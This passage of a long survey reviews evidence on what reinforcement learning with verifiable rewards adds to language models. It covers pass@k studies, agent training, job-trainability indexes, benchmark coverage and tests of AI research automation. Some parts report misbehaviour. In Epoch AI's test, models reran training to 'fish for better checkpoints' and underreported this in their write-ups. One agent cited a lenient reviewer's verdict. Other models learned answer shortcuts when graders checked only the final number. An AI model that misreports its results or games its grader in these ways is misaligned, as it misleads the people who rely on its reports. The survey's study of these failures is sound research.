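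The judge, a model with only 8 billion parameters, may favour solutions laid out like the trained model's over messier ones that are equally sound, although Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The result still shows that part of the starting model's success at large k came from flawed reasoning. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model learned to answer most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers also rested on flawed reasoning.

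Another objection is that the models were trained too little or on too narrow a range of problems. Wen and colleagues cite a study of prolonged training that found new reasoning patterns but also a loss in pass@k. They cite another, covering mathematics and code, in which pass@k improved for k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues found that more training made pass@256 worse, but their run lasted only 450 steps on one kind of problem. They leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the starting model.

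### Pretrained tendencies and shortcuts

Two studies from October 2025 looked at what the gains consist of. Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, pretrained small models of about 45 million parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The tasks applied operations to short strings of characters, such as replacing each character according to a fixed map or moving the first character to the end. Models pretrained only on repeating a single operation scored 0% on tasks that combined the two, and GRPO on the combined tasks did not help. When combined tasks made up just 2.5% of the pretraining data, the models scored 75% before GRPO, which added at most 10 percentage points.

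Ordinary models also gained most where their pretraining suited the task. GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 31.2 points on MATH500 and 5.2 points on a test about drugs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 1.4 and 16.7 points on the same tests, respectively.

Ni and colleagues also prove a limit. At the theoretical optimum, which follows the same formula as in *PivotRL*, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), where β is the penalty strength, so odds of zero stay at zero. The theorem restricts small nonzero odds very little, because at β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is about 72 billion. In practice, the obstacle is finding a correct answer to reinforce.

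A measured score of 0% also doesn't prove that a model has no chance of solving a task. Ni and colleagues pretrained models only on two-step and three-step tasks, which already included the single step. These models scored 0% on one-step tasks, but GRPO on one-step tasks raised their score to about 6%.

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two puzzles, rewarding only the final number. In one, the model has to find the longest increasing sequence in a list and give its length. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the sequence is 335, 452, 606 and the answer is 3. After training, the model gave the right number more consistently but rarely identified the sequence, and it soon stopped writing out its reasoning. A simple statistical model predicted its answers well from features such as the length of the list and how often the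 values rise (R² of 0.74, where 1 is perfect), but the same method could not predict the starting model's answers at all. Training apparently taught the model to estimate the length without working it out.

Part of the problem was that the grader did not check for the exact sequence, much as a grader might check only the total of a refund report. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact sequence, the model's most common answer was the right sequence for about 42% of lists, up from 8%.

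On the other puzzle, which was to schedule as many non-overlapping activities as possible, rewarding the number alone worked much better. The share of puzzles for which at least one of 256 attempts gave the exact schedule rose from 14% to about 64%. Checking only the number of activities would have hidden this gain, because the number was small and the starting model could guess it almost every time.

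### Agents that use one search to plan the next

All these models answered in a single turn, whereas an agent can act on what it finds. The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (April 2026) still described trained models as largely staying within the limits of the starting model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) reported that training could extend those limits for agents.

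They varied the number of attempts, k, and the interaction budget, T, and measured pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds within T searches. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on expert rollouts, then tested it on 100 new questions of each kind. "Comparison" questions need two independent searches. "Bridge" questions need a search that depends on the result of an earlier one, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The table gives the percentage solved, with up to five searches for the comparison and bridge questions.

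| Questions | Attempts | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 64 | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison | 1 | 18.6 | 39.8 | 27.8 |
| Comparison | 64 | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Bridge | 1 | 36.3 | 27.4 | 33.5 |
| Bridge | 64 | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On bridge questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning was slightly behind with one attempt, drew level at about four, and was furthest ahead at 64. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, the model could solve fewer bridge questions than before.

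The trained model's lead at 64 attempts rests on only six questions, five that only it solved and one that only the starting model solved. If each question were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The contrast with supervised fine-tuning is stronger, with a split of nine questions to one, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

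Zhai and colleagues attribute that contrast to the learning signal, because both methods used the same 200 questions. But fine-tuning used only one expert rollout per question, while reinforcement learning generated 16,000 attempts in total. In 64 attempts at a bridge question, the fine-tuned model tried about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on more varied rollouts might have avoided the loss.

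Allowing more searches did not widen the gap. With 64 attempts at each bridge question, the trained model solved four more questions than the starting model when allowed one search, four more with two, two more with three and four more with five. The starting model solved 67% of bridge questions with a single search, presumably by remembering or guessing the second fact. Many of these questions therefore did not require two linked searches.

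The five newly solved questions still suggest that training changed how the model used the first paragraph it found. The starting model typically found the right paragraph, but then repeated its question or took the wrong name from the text. The trained model copied the right name into its next search.

### Better recovery, without better steps

In November 2026, Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined longer interactions in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task: FrozenLake (the ice-crossing game), function calling, database queries, and programming problems in which the model submits a program, sees the test results and revises it. The trained models outperformed the starting models at every k up to 128. The result also held with PPO and GiGPO, with two other models, and on Terminal-Bench.

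This lead depended on having enough turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. "Varied limits" means a modified form of training.

| Task (full turn limit) | Turns allowed | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | A quarter | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| | All | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
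| Programming (10) | A quarter | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| | All | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Function calling (24) | A quarter | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| | All | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries (10) | A quarter | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| | All | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

With a quarter of the turns, ordinary GRPO training left the model worse than before on three tasks and no better on the fourth. The largest reversal was in the 8-billion-parameter model's programming score, which fell from 42.8% to 31.5% with the reduced limit but rose from 56.8% to 66.5% with the full limit. The programming tasks are still possible under tight limits, since the model can submit a complete solution on its first turn. The prompt also told the model how many turns remained.

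To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the two 4-billion-parameter models on single actions. They collected situations from halfway through both models' attempts and had each model propose 16 next actions in every situation. In FrozenLake, they calculated exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards. In programming, they measured the share of unit tests that the next program passed.

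| Situation | Measure | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any point in an attempt | Trained model's actions better | 42.8% of cases | 46.8% of cases |
| Just after an error | Trained model's actions better | 65.7% of cases | 67.3% of cases |
| Just after an error | Trained model went on to succeed | 51.3% | 38.5% |
| Just after an error | Starting model went on to succeed | 38.6% | 22.9% |

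Training had therefore not made the average step better and may have made it slightly worse. The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes and did relatively better late in an attempt. During the programming run, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.33 while the quality of single steps fell by about 0.10. An outcome reward gives the model the same credit for a careless program followed by a good repair as for a program that works the first time.

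The errors in this test were artificial, and Zhu and colleagues call them proxies for real errors. In FrozenLake, a random move took the player further from the goal, and in the programming tasks a weaker model damaged the code. They also collected 191 failed function calls that the models had made themselves. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the starting model.

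GiGPO's credit for individual steps helped in FrozenLake, where situations recur, but not in programming. Varying the turn limit during training was a more general remedy. Each group of rollouts got a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full budget, and unfinished attempts earned no reward. Across both model sizes and all three algorithms, this raised scores by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the full turn limit and did not lower the average at the full limit.

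Office agents can't undo some mistakes, so learning to correct errors doesn't always help them. A model that has learned to check and correct its refund report may do well when it has 50 turns and a draft folder. This skill is much less useful if the company limits the model to 12 turns to save money or lets it issue refunds directly.

### How ordinary steps add up to a rare sequence

Suppose two models differ only in how well they recover from errors. On each step of the 40-step refund report, both succeed on the first try 70% of the time and can retry once if they fail. The retry succeeds 20% of the time for the starting model and 80% for the trained one, so the chance of completing a step is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 for the starting model and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 for the trained one.

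| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| First try at a step succeeds | 70% | 70% |
| Whole report succeeds, retries allowed | 0.0017% | 8.4% |
| Whole report succeeds, only 40 turns | 0.00006% | 0.00006% |
| Pass@128, retries allowed | 0.2% | Over 99.9% |

The starting model often takes each action in the successful report, but it takes them all in the same attempt only about once in 58,000 tries, so a test with 128 attempts would almost certainly record a failure. With only 40 turns, there is no room for retries and the advantage disappears. Starting with shorter tasks could still allow training to begin, since a ten-step report would succeed 6.4% of the time.

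Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast between steps and sequences on Terminal-Bench. On average, the starting model gave the trained model's actions only about seven times less probability than its own, with average negative log-probabilities of 12.20 and 10.25. Over 20 actions, that difference would compound to a factor of about 10¹⁷. For whole successful rollouts, including the written reasoning, the average log-ratio between the two models' probabilities was about 228, a factor of about 10⁹⁹. These ratios depend on exact wording, so a model that only phrased its reasoning differently would also produce a huge ratio. The pass@k results are therefore better evidence of a change in what the model can do.

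Whether a rare combination of familiar steps counts as a new ability depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. Because a language model gives almost any text some probability, nearly every solvable problem is inside that boundary before training starts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of samples, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

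A definition of a new ability that fixes the number of attempts and turns is more useful. A finance department can't use a model that produces one correct report in 58,000, but it could use one that succeeds once in 12, if it can recognise the correct report. By that definition, training has added an ability, even though it added no new kind of step. This is compatible with Zhai and colleagues' explanation of their result, that training shifts probability towards strategies the model already had.

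### What a finite number of attempts can't prove

If a model fails all 64 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. After 1,024 failures, the upper limit is 0.3%. No number of failures proves that the rate is zero, but a single success, if graded correctly, proves that the model can solve the problem.

Lists of "new" problems are therefore partly noise. If the trained and starting models both solve a problem 1% of the time, and each gets 64 attempts, there is a 25% chance that only the trained model will solve it and the same chance that only the starting model will. Some of the five bridge questions could be such cases. A lead that lasts to k = 128 might also vanish at k = 1,000, since some of the crossings in mathematics came only after hundreds of attempts. Results also depend on prompts and sampling settings, and Zhai and colleagues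 tested only one temperature, the setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are.

For long tasks, researchers could learn more by splitting the task into stretches than by adding attempts. They could save the environment after steps 10, 20 and 30 of a successful refund report, then test the starting model on each of the four ten-step stretches. In the example above, it would complete each stretch 6.4% of the time, which a few hundred attempts could measure. Multiplying the four rates would give an estimate of its chance of completing the whole report by the same route. Without splitting the task, it would take tens of thousands of full attempts to see even one such success.

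## Job surveys and frontier-model tests on work that is hard to check

Every experiment described so far used tasks that already had a grader, so we can't tell from them how much paid work could have a grader. Two groups have tried to estimate this by going through the American economy job by job, and others have tested the strongest models on work that a program can't easily score.

### An index of trainable occupations

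In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (May 2026), Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimated how feasible it would be to train a model on each part of nearly every job in the United States. They started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 894 occupations down into 17,951 duties (which O*NET calls "tasks"). They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model score each duty with its occupation named, because the same words can describe very different work. A statistical assistant who prepares reports formats tables of numbers, for example, while a chief sustainability officer who prepares reports weighs evidence and other people's views.

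Duties that require physical work, such as lifting or laying stone, first received a score of zero, because the index covers only environments that exist in software. This removed 40.7% of the duties. Gemini then scored the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, writing a justification before each score.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average score | The refund report |
|---|---|---|---|
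| Verification | A program can check the result | 4.5 | Easy for the total, hard for the written summary |
| Simulation | A digital copy of the setting is cheap and faithful | 5.4 | A developer can copy the mailbox and database |
| Observability | The information needed is in digital form | 5.5 | Mostly, though some rules may be only in an accountant's head |
| Variability | Cases are alike and need narrow expertise | 3.7 | Much the same report every month |
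| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 4.4 | About 40 steps, many of them linked |
| Feedback | Signals are frequent and specific | 4.6 | Separate checks on the list, total and flags |
| Tools | The work can run through code or commands | 6.1 | Queries and cell edits can |
| Output | The work leaves a product that can be graded alone | 6.4 | A saved spreadsheet |

If S is the average of a duty's eight scores, its place on the index is

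100 × (S − 1) / 9

so straight ones give 0 and straight tens give 100. An occupation's score is the average over its duties, weighted by their importance.

Data entry keyers scored highest, at 71.0, and payroll clerks (66.0) and bookkeepers (62.3) were also in the top ten. Office and administrative jobs averaged 49.2, slightly above computing and mathematical jobs at 47.1, while construction jobs averaged 8.2 and dishwashers scored zero. Scores were highest among workers with upper-middle wages, and mid-level staff scored higher (36.7) than new starters (33.6) or executives (26.8).

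The verification scores are a better guide to usable rewards than the overall index. Half of the digital duties scored 4 or lower for verification, towards the end of the scale where even experts disagree about what good work is. Output scores were much higher on average, so most digital work apparently leaves something to inspect, but it is often unclear how to grade it.

Averaging hides this problem. A duty with a 1 for verification and an 8 for everything else would score 68, about the same as the work of a correspondence clerk, even though nobody could write a reward for it. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by pointing out that a duty that can be checked but not simulated is no more trainable than one that can be simulated but not checked. That seems a better argument for the lowest score than for the average. Such duties may be rare, since one common factor explains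 65% of the variation in the eight scores. But that factor could also come from Gemini's scoring, if one overall rating of each duty influenced all eight scores.

The index has had little validation. The paper's abstract says the scoring rubric was validated against confirmed deployment cases, but the paper presents no such comparison, and its conclusion lists validation against human experts and actual automation as future work. The paper does compare its results with an earlier index by Eloundou and colleagues, which estimates how far language models could speed up each duty. The two indexes correlate at 0.88 across all occupations, but at only 0.15 once physical duties are excluded, so their overall correlation comes mostly from separating physical work from other work. The low correlation for non-physical duties may mean that the indexes measure different things, as intended, or that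 one of them is mostly noise.

The evidence from job advertisements is weak as well. After ChatGPT's release, openings fell by 2.9% for each standard deviation increase in exposure on the index, with a p-value of 0.085. The exposure scores are also partly a forecast, because Gemini was instructed to count training methods that might plausibly exist within five years.

### A map of what benchmarks cover

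Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how much work existing benchmarks test. The company chose 29 benchmarks and had a language model match each of their prompts to O*NET duties. Of 18,797 duties, only 924 had at least five matching prompts, and 208 of the 923 occupations contained at least one such duty. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on duties with little or no coverage.

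Mercor sells tasks and evaluations, so it benefits if customers believe there are large gaps to fill. Its own benchmarks are also on the list. It does acknowledge that any incomplete list makes coverage look too low. It also limited the number of benchmarks per group of jobs and left out benchmarks that models have largely solved.

Physical work accounts for much of the gap. If about 41% of duties are physical, as in the index, and benchmarks cover none of them, then benchmarks cover about 8% of the remaining duties, compared with 5% of all duties.

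Work that no benchmark covers may still be checkable. Office and administrative jobs had the highest average on the index, yet Mercor found benchmark coverage in only 21 of 51 such occupations, compared with 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics. The benchmarks cover lawyers' duties heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is probably easier to check. Mercor found that coverage rises with the total wages paid in an occupation, so benchmark builders seem to have started with the largest markets. A duty that a benchmark does cover may be only partly checkable. For example, a benchmark can test whether a contract contains the right clauses without testing whether the client should sign it.

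### Fast progress on checkable tasks, slower progress on judgement

The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

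METR found that models also improved on hard-to-score tasks, but from a lower level. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

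METR's estimate of the doubling time is more certain than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The 27-hour figure would then range from about 12 to 62 hours.

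Everyday work inside AI companies may be harder than the benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, or from differences in how the companies measure the length of a task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees.

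### Reinventing a training method

A research project can be open-ended even when its final result has a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique for post-training language models. Epoch AI compared their techniques with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access.

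Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's share was 2% in Owen's full report of the same title (2026), which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This can make a useless method look good. If a method's score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

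Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't match its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad experiments. A shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work.

### Research that its original authors rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used human graders. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to review its output. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget.

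The agent reviewed the literature, did all the engineering, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The reviewers found the agent's first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was that the agent stopped exploring too early when ideas failed. On the personas question, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. On the other question, it tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One reviewer called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts. The agent also left more than half of its model budget unspent in both runs.

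A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness failed in much the same way, so the first harness is unlikely to be the whole cause. Sol spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the reviewers' objections are specific enough that bias alone seems unlikely to explain both rejections.

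They say they could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, the 2% may understate what the underlying model can do.

### Why these tests don't measure the effect of RLVR

All these tests use finished models, which differ from earlier ones in size, pre-training data, imitation training, preference tuning and harness as well as in reinforcement learning. Developers don't release their best models as they were just before RLVR, so outsiders can't compare versions from before and after it. When METR finds progress on hard-to-score tasks, the cause could be skills carried over from checkable work, direct training with rubrics, or a better pre-trained model.

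The weaker results on judgement don't prove that RLVR has reached a limit either. Pre-training data contains plenty of finished code and papers, but few records of how researchers decided to abandon an idea. A model could lack judgement for that reason alone. Epoch AI's test fits especially poorly with the theory that models fail only where no grader exists, because software could measure its final result.

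Kirgis and colleagues found that the agent wrote better and read the literature more thoroughly with extra reasoning than with none. RLVR largely develops reasoning, so this hints that RLVR has some benefit for open-ended work. But they also changed the harness between the two sets of runs, and switching reasoning off does not remove the training behind it.

A proper test would train two copies of the same model for the same length of time, one with checkable tasks and one without, and have experts grade their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. Yin and colleagues ran a similar test with a small model and single answers, but used a model as the grader.

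### Training on open-ended work

Developers can also train on open-ended work directly, with rubrics or reward models. A rubric for the finance director's summary might require that it name the three largest causes of the rise in refunds, quote figures that match the spreadsheet and fit on one page. A judging model could check most of that, but someone who knows the business would still have to judge whether the causes were right.

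Training on chat requests with a reward model gave Yin and colleagues a large gain in conversation, which is still one of the best-measured results from 2026. But the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge, and nobody has shown that it holds for a research project lasting days.

Research would be a natural next target if AI reviewers were good enough to supply the reward. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this. Their agent could send drafts to a reviewing model, which accepted none of them in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. But both of the agent's papers were bad, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can recognise bad research or would reject any paper. In GRPO, a reviewer that gave every draft the same verdict would provide no learning signal.

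A subtler weakness was that the reviews mentioned the fatal flaws, such as hand-picked data, alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as similarly important. It mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. A rubric that gives partial credit would encourage the same behaviour unless its author added a gate like the one Surge used for code. To do that, the author would need to know in advance which flaw will be fatal.

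External reviewing tools also gave conflicting verdicts. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, and the agent cited that verdict in its final report. Training a model against such a reviewer would reward it for drafts of that quality.

Training on research projects this long would also be slow and expensive. The agent spent about $1,200 on model use for the tabular-data paper, so a group of eight rollouts would cost nearly $10,000 before any GPU time, compared with $60 at the $7.50 per rollout in Mechanize's forecast. Each group would take six days, so a hundred updates in sequence would take more than a year and a half. Developers would probably have to train on shorter pieces of research, such as choosing the next experiment, and find a way to grade them.

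### Does every job need its own data?

If skills transfer poorly and judges are unreliable, the obvious solution is to collect data for each kind of work separately. Two findings support this: Xi and colleagues found weak transfer between simple environments, and many rules differ between companies. However, Surge's training on office work also improved software repair, which is evidence against it.

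The index counts 10,640 digital duties, which gives a rough idea of the scale. A developer that bought 1,000 tasks for each duty, at $1,000 per task, would spend about $10.6 billion. That is roughly ten times what Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments in a year, but still within the industry's reach. If two thirds of the money went to experts at $100 an hour, it would pay for about 71 million hours, or a year's work for some 35,000 people. The figure of 1,000 tasks per duty is only a guess, and a single duty such as drafting legal documents covers everything from wills to patent applications. The data would also need updating whenever the software or rules changed.

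Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the opposing case in its essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). It accepts that automating the whole economy with today's training methods would need a huge amount of data, but predicts that developers won't be using those methods by then. In its scenario, AI first becomes good enough at AI research to speed up that research dramatically inside a data centre. It then discovers a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and only afterwards learns most other jobs.

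The argument depends on a distinction between a trained model and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the algorithm from Google DeepMind, can learn either game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound, and human learning evolved on the savanna but can be used to learn string theory. Forethought concludes that an efficient learning algorithm developed on digital tasks would probably work on real jobs too, even if the models trained along the way did not.

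Collecting the remaining data would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the recordings would cover over 300 years of work in that job. Companies may refuse to share what makes them competitive, but Forethought expects AI developers to offer high prices for the data, or to train a private model for each company. It guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year.

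AlphaZero only partly supports the argument. It shows that one algorithm can learn several games, but it learned each one by playing itself millions of times in a perfect simulator with a clear winner. An accounts department has no such simulator and no equally clear measure of success. People can learn from few examples, so such learning is possible, but this doesn't show that an AI will soon be able to do it.

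Recordings also show what people did but not whether it was right, so someone would still have to decide, for example, whether a goodwill voucher counts as a refund. Better algorithms could greatly reduce the number of examples needed per job, but they would not remove the need for a correct answer.

Forethought concedes that, in the period before its scenario begins, generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems "fairly limited". If that continues, developers may have to build data for most parts of AI research, for example by recording researchers' screens or making many environments that together cover the work. Forethought accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of research. A developer that wants a model to reconcile refunds in 2027 may therefore still have to buy refund tasks, and the two sides disagree less about the next few years than they first appear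 to.

The failed research projects suggest that the first stage of the scenario is not complete, but AI can speed up research without carrying out whole projects. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

Early signs suggest that models are getting better at learning on the job, one of the routes Forethought proposes. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models took notes on a complex board game and were no better after 30 attempts. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially, which they did over ten playthroughs. A board game has fixed rules and a clear result, so it is still very different from office work. Researchers could track this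 trend in real work by counting how many examples of an unfamiliar job each new model needs to reach, say, 80% success. If the count falls from thousands to dozens, buying data for every job will matter much less.
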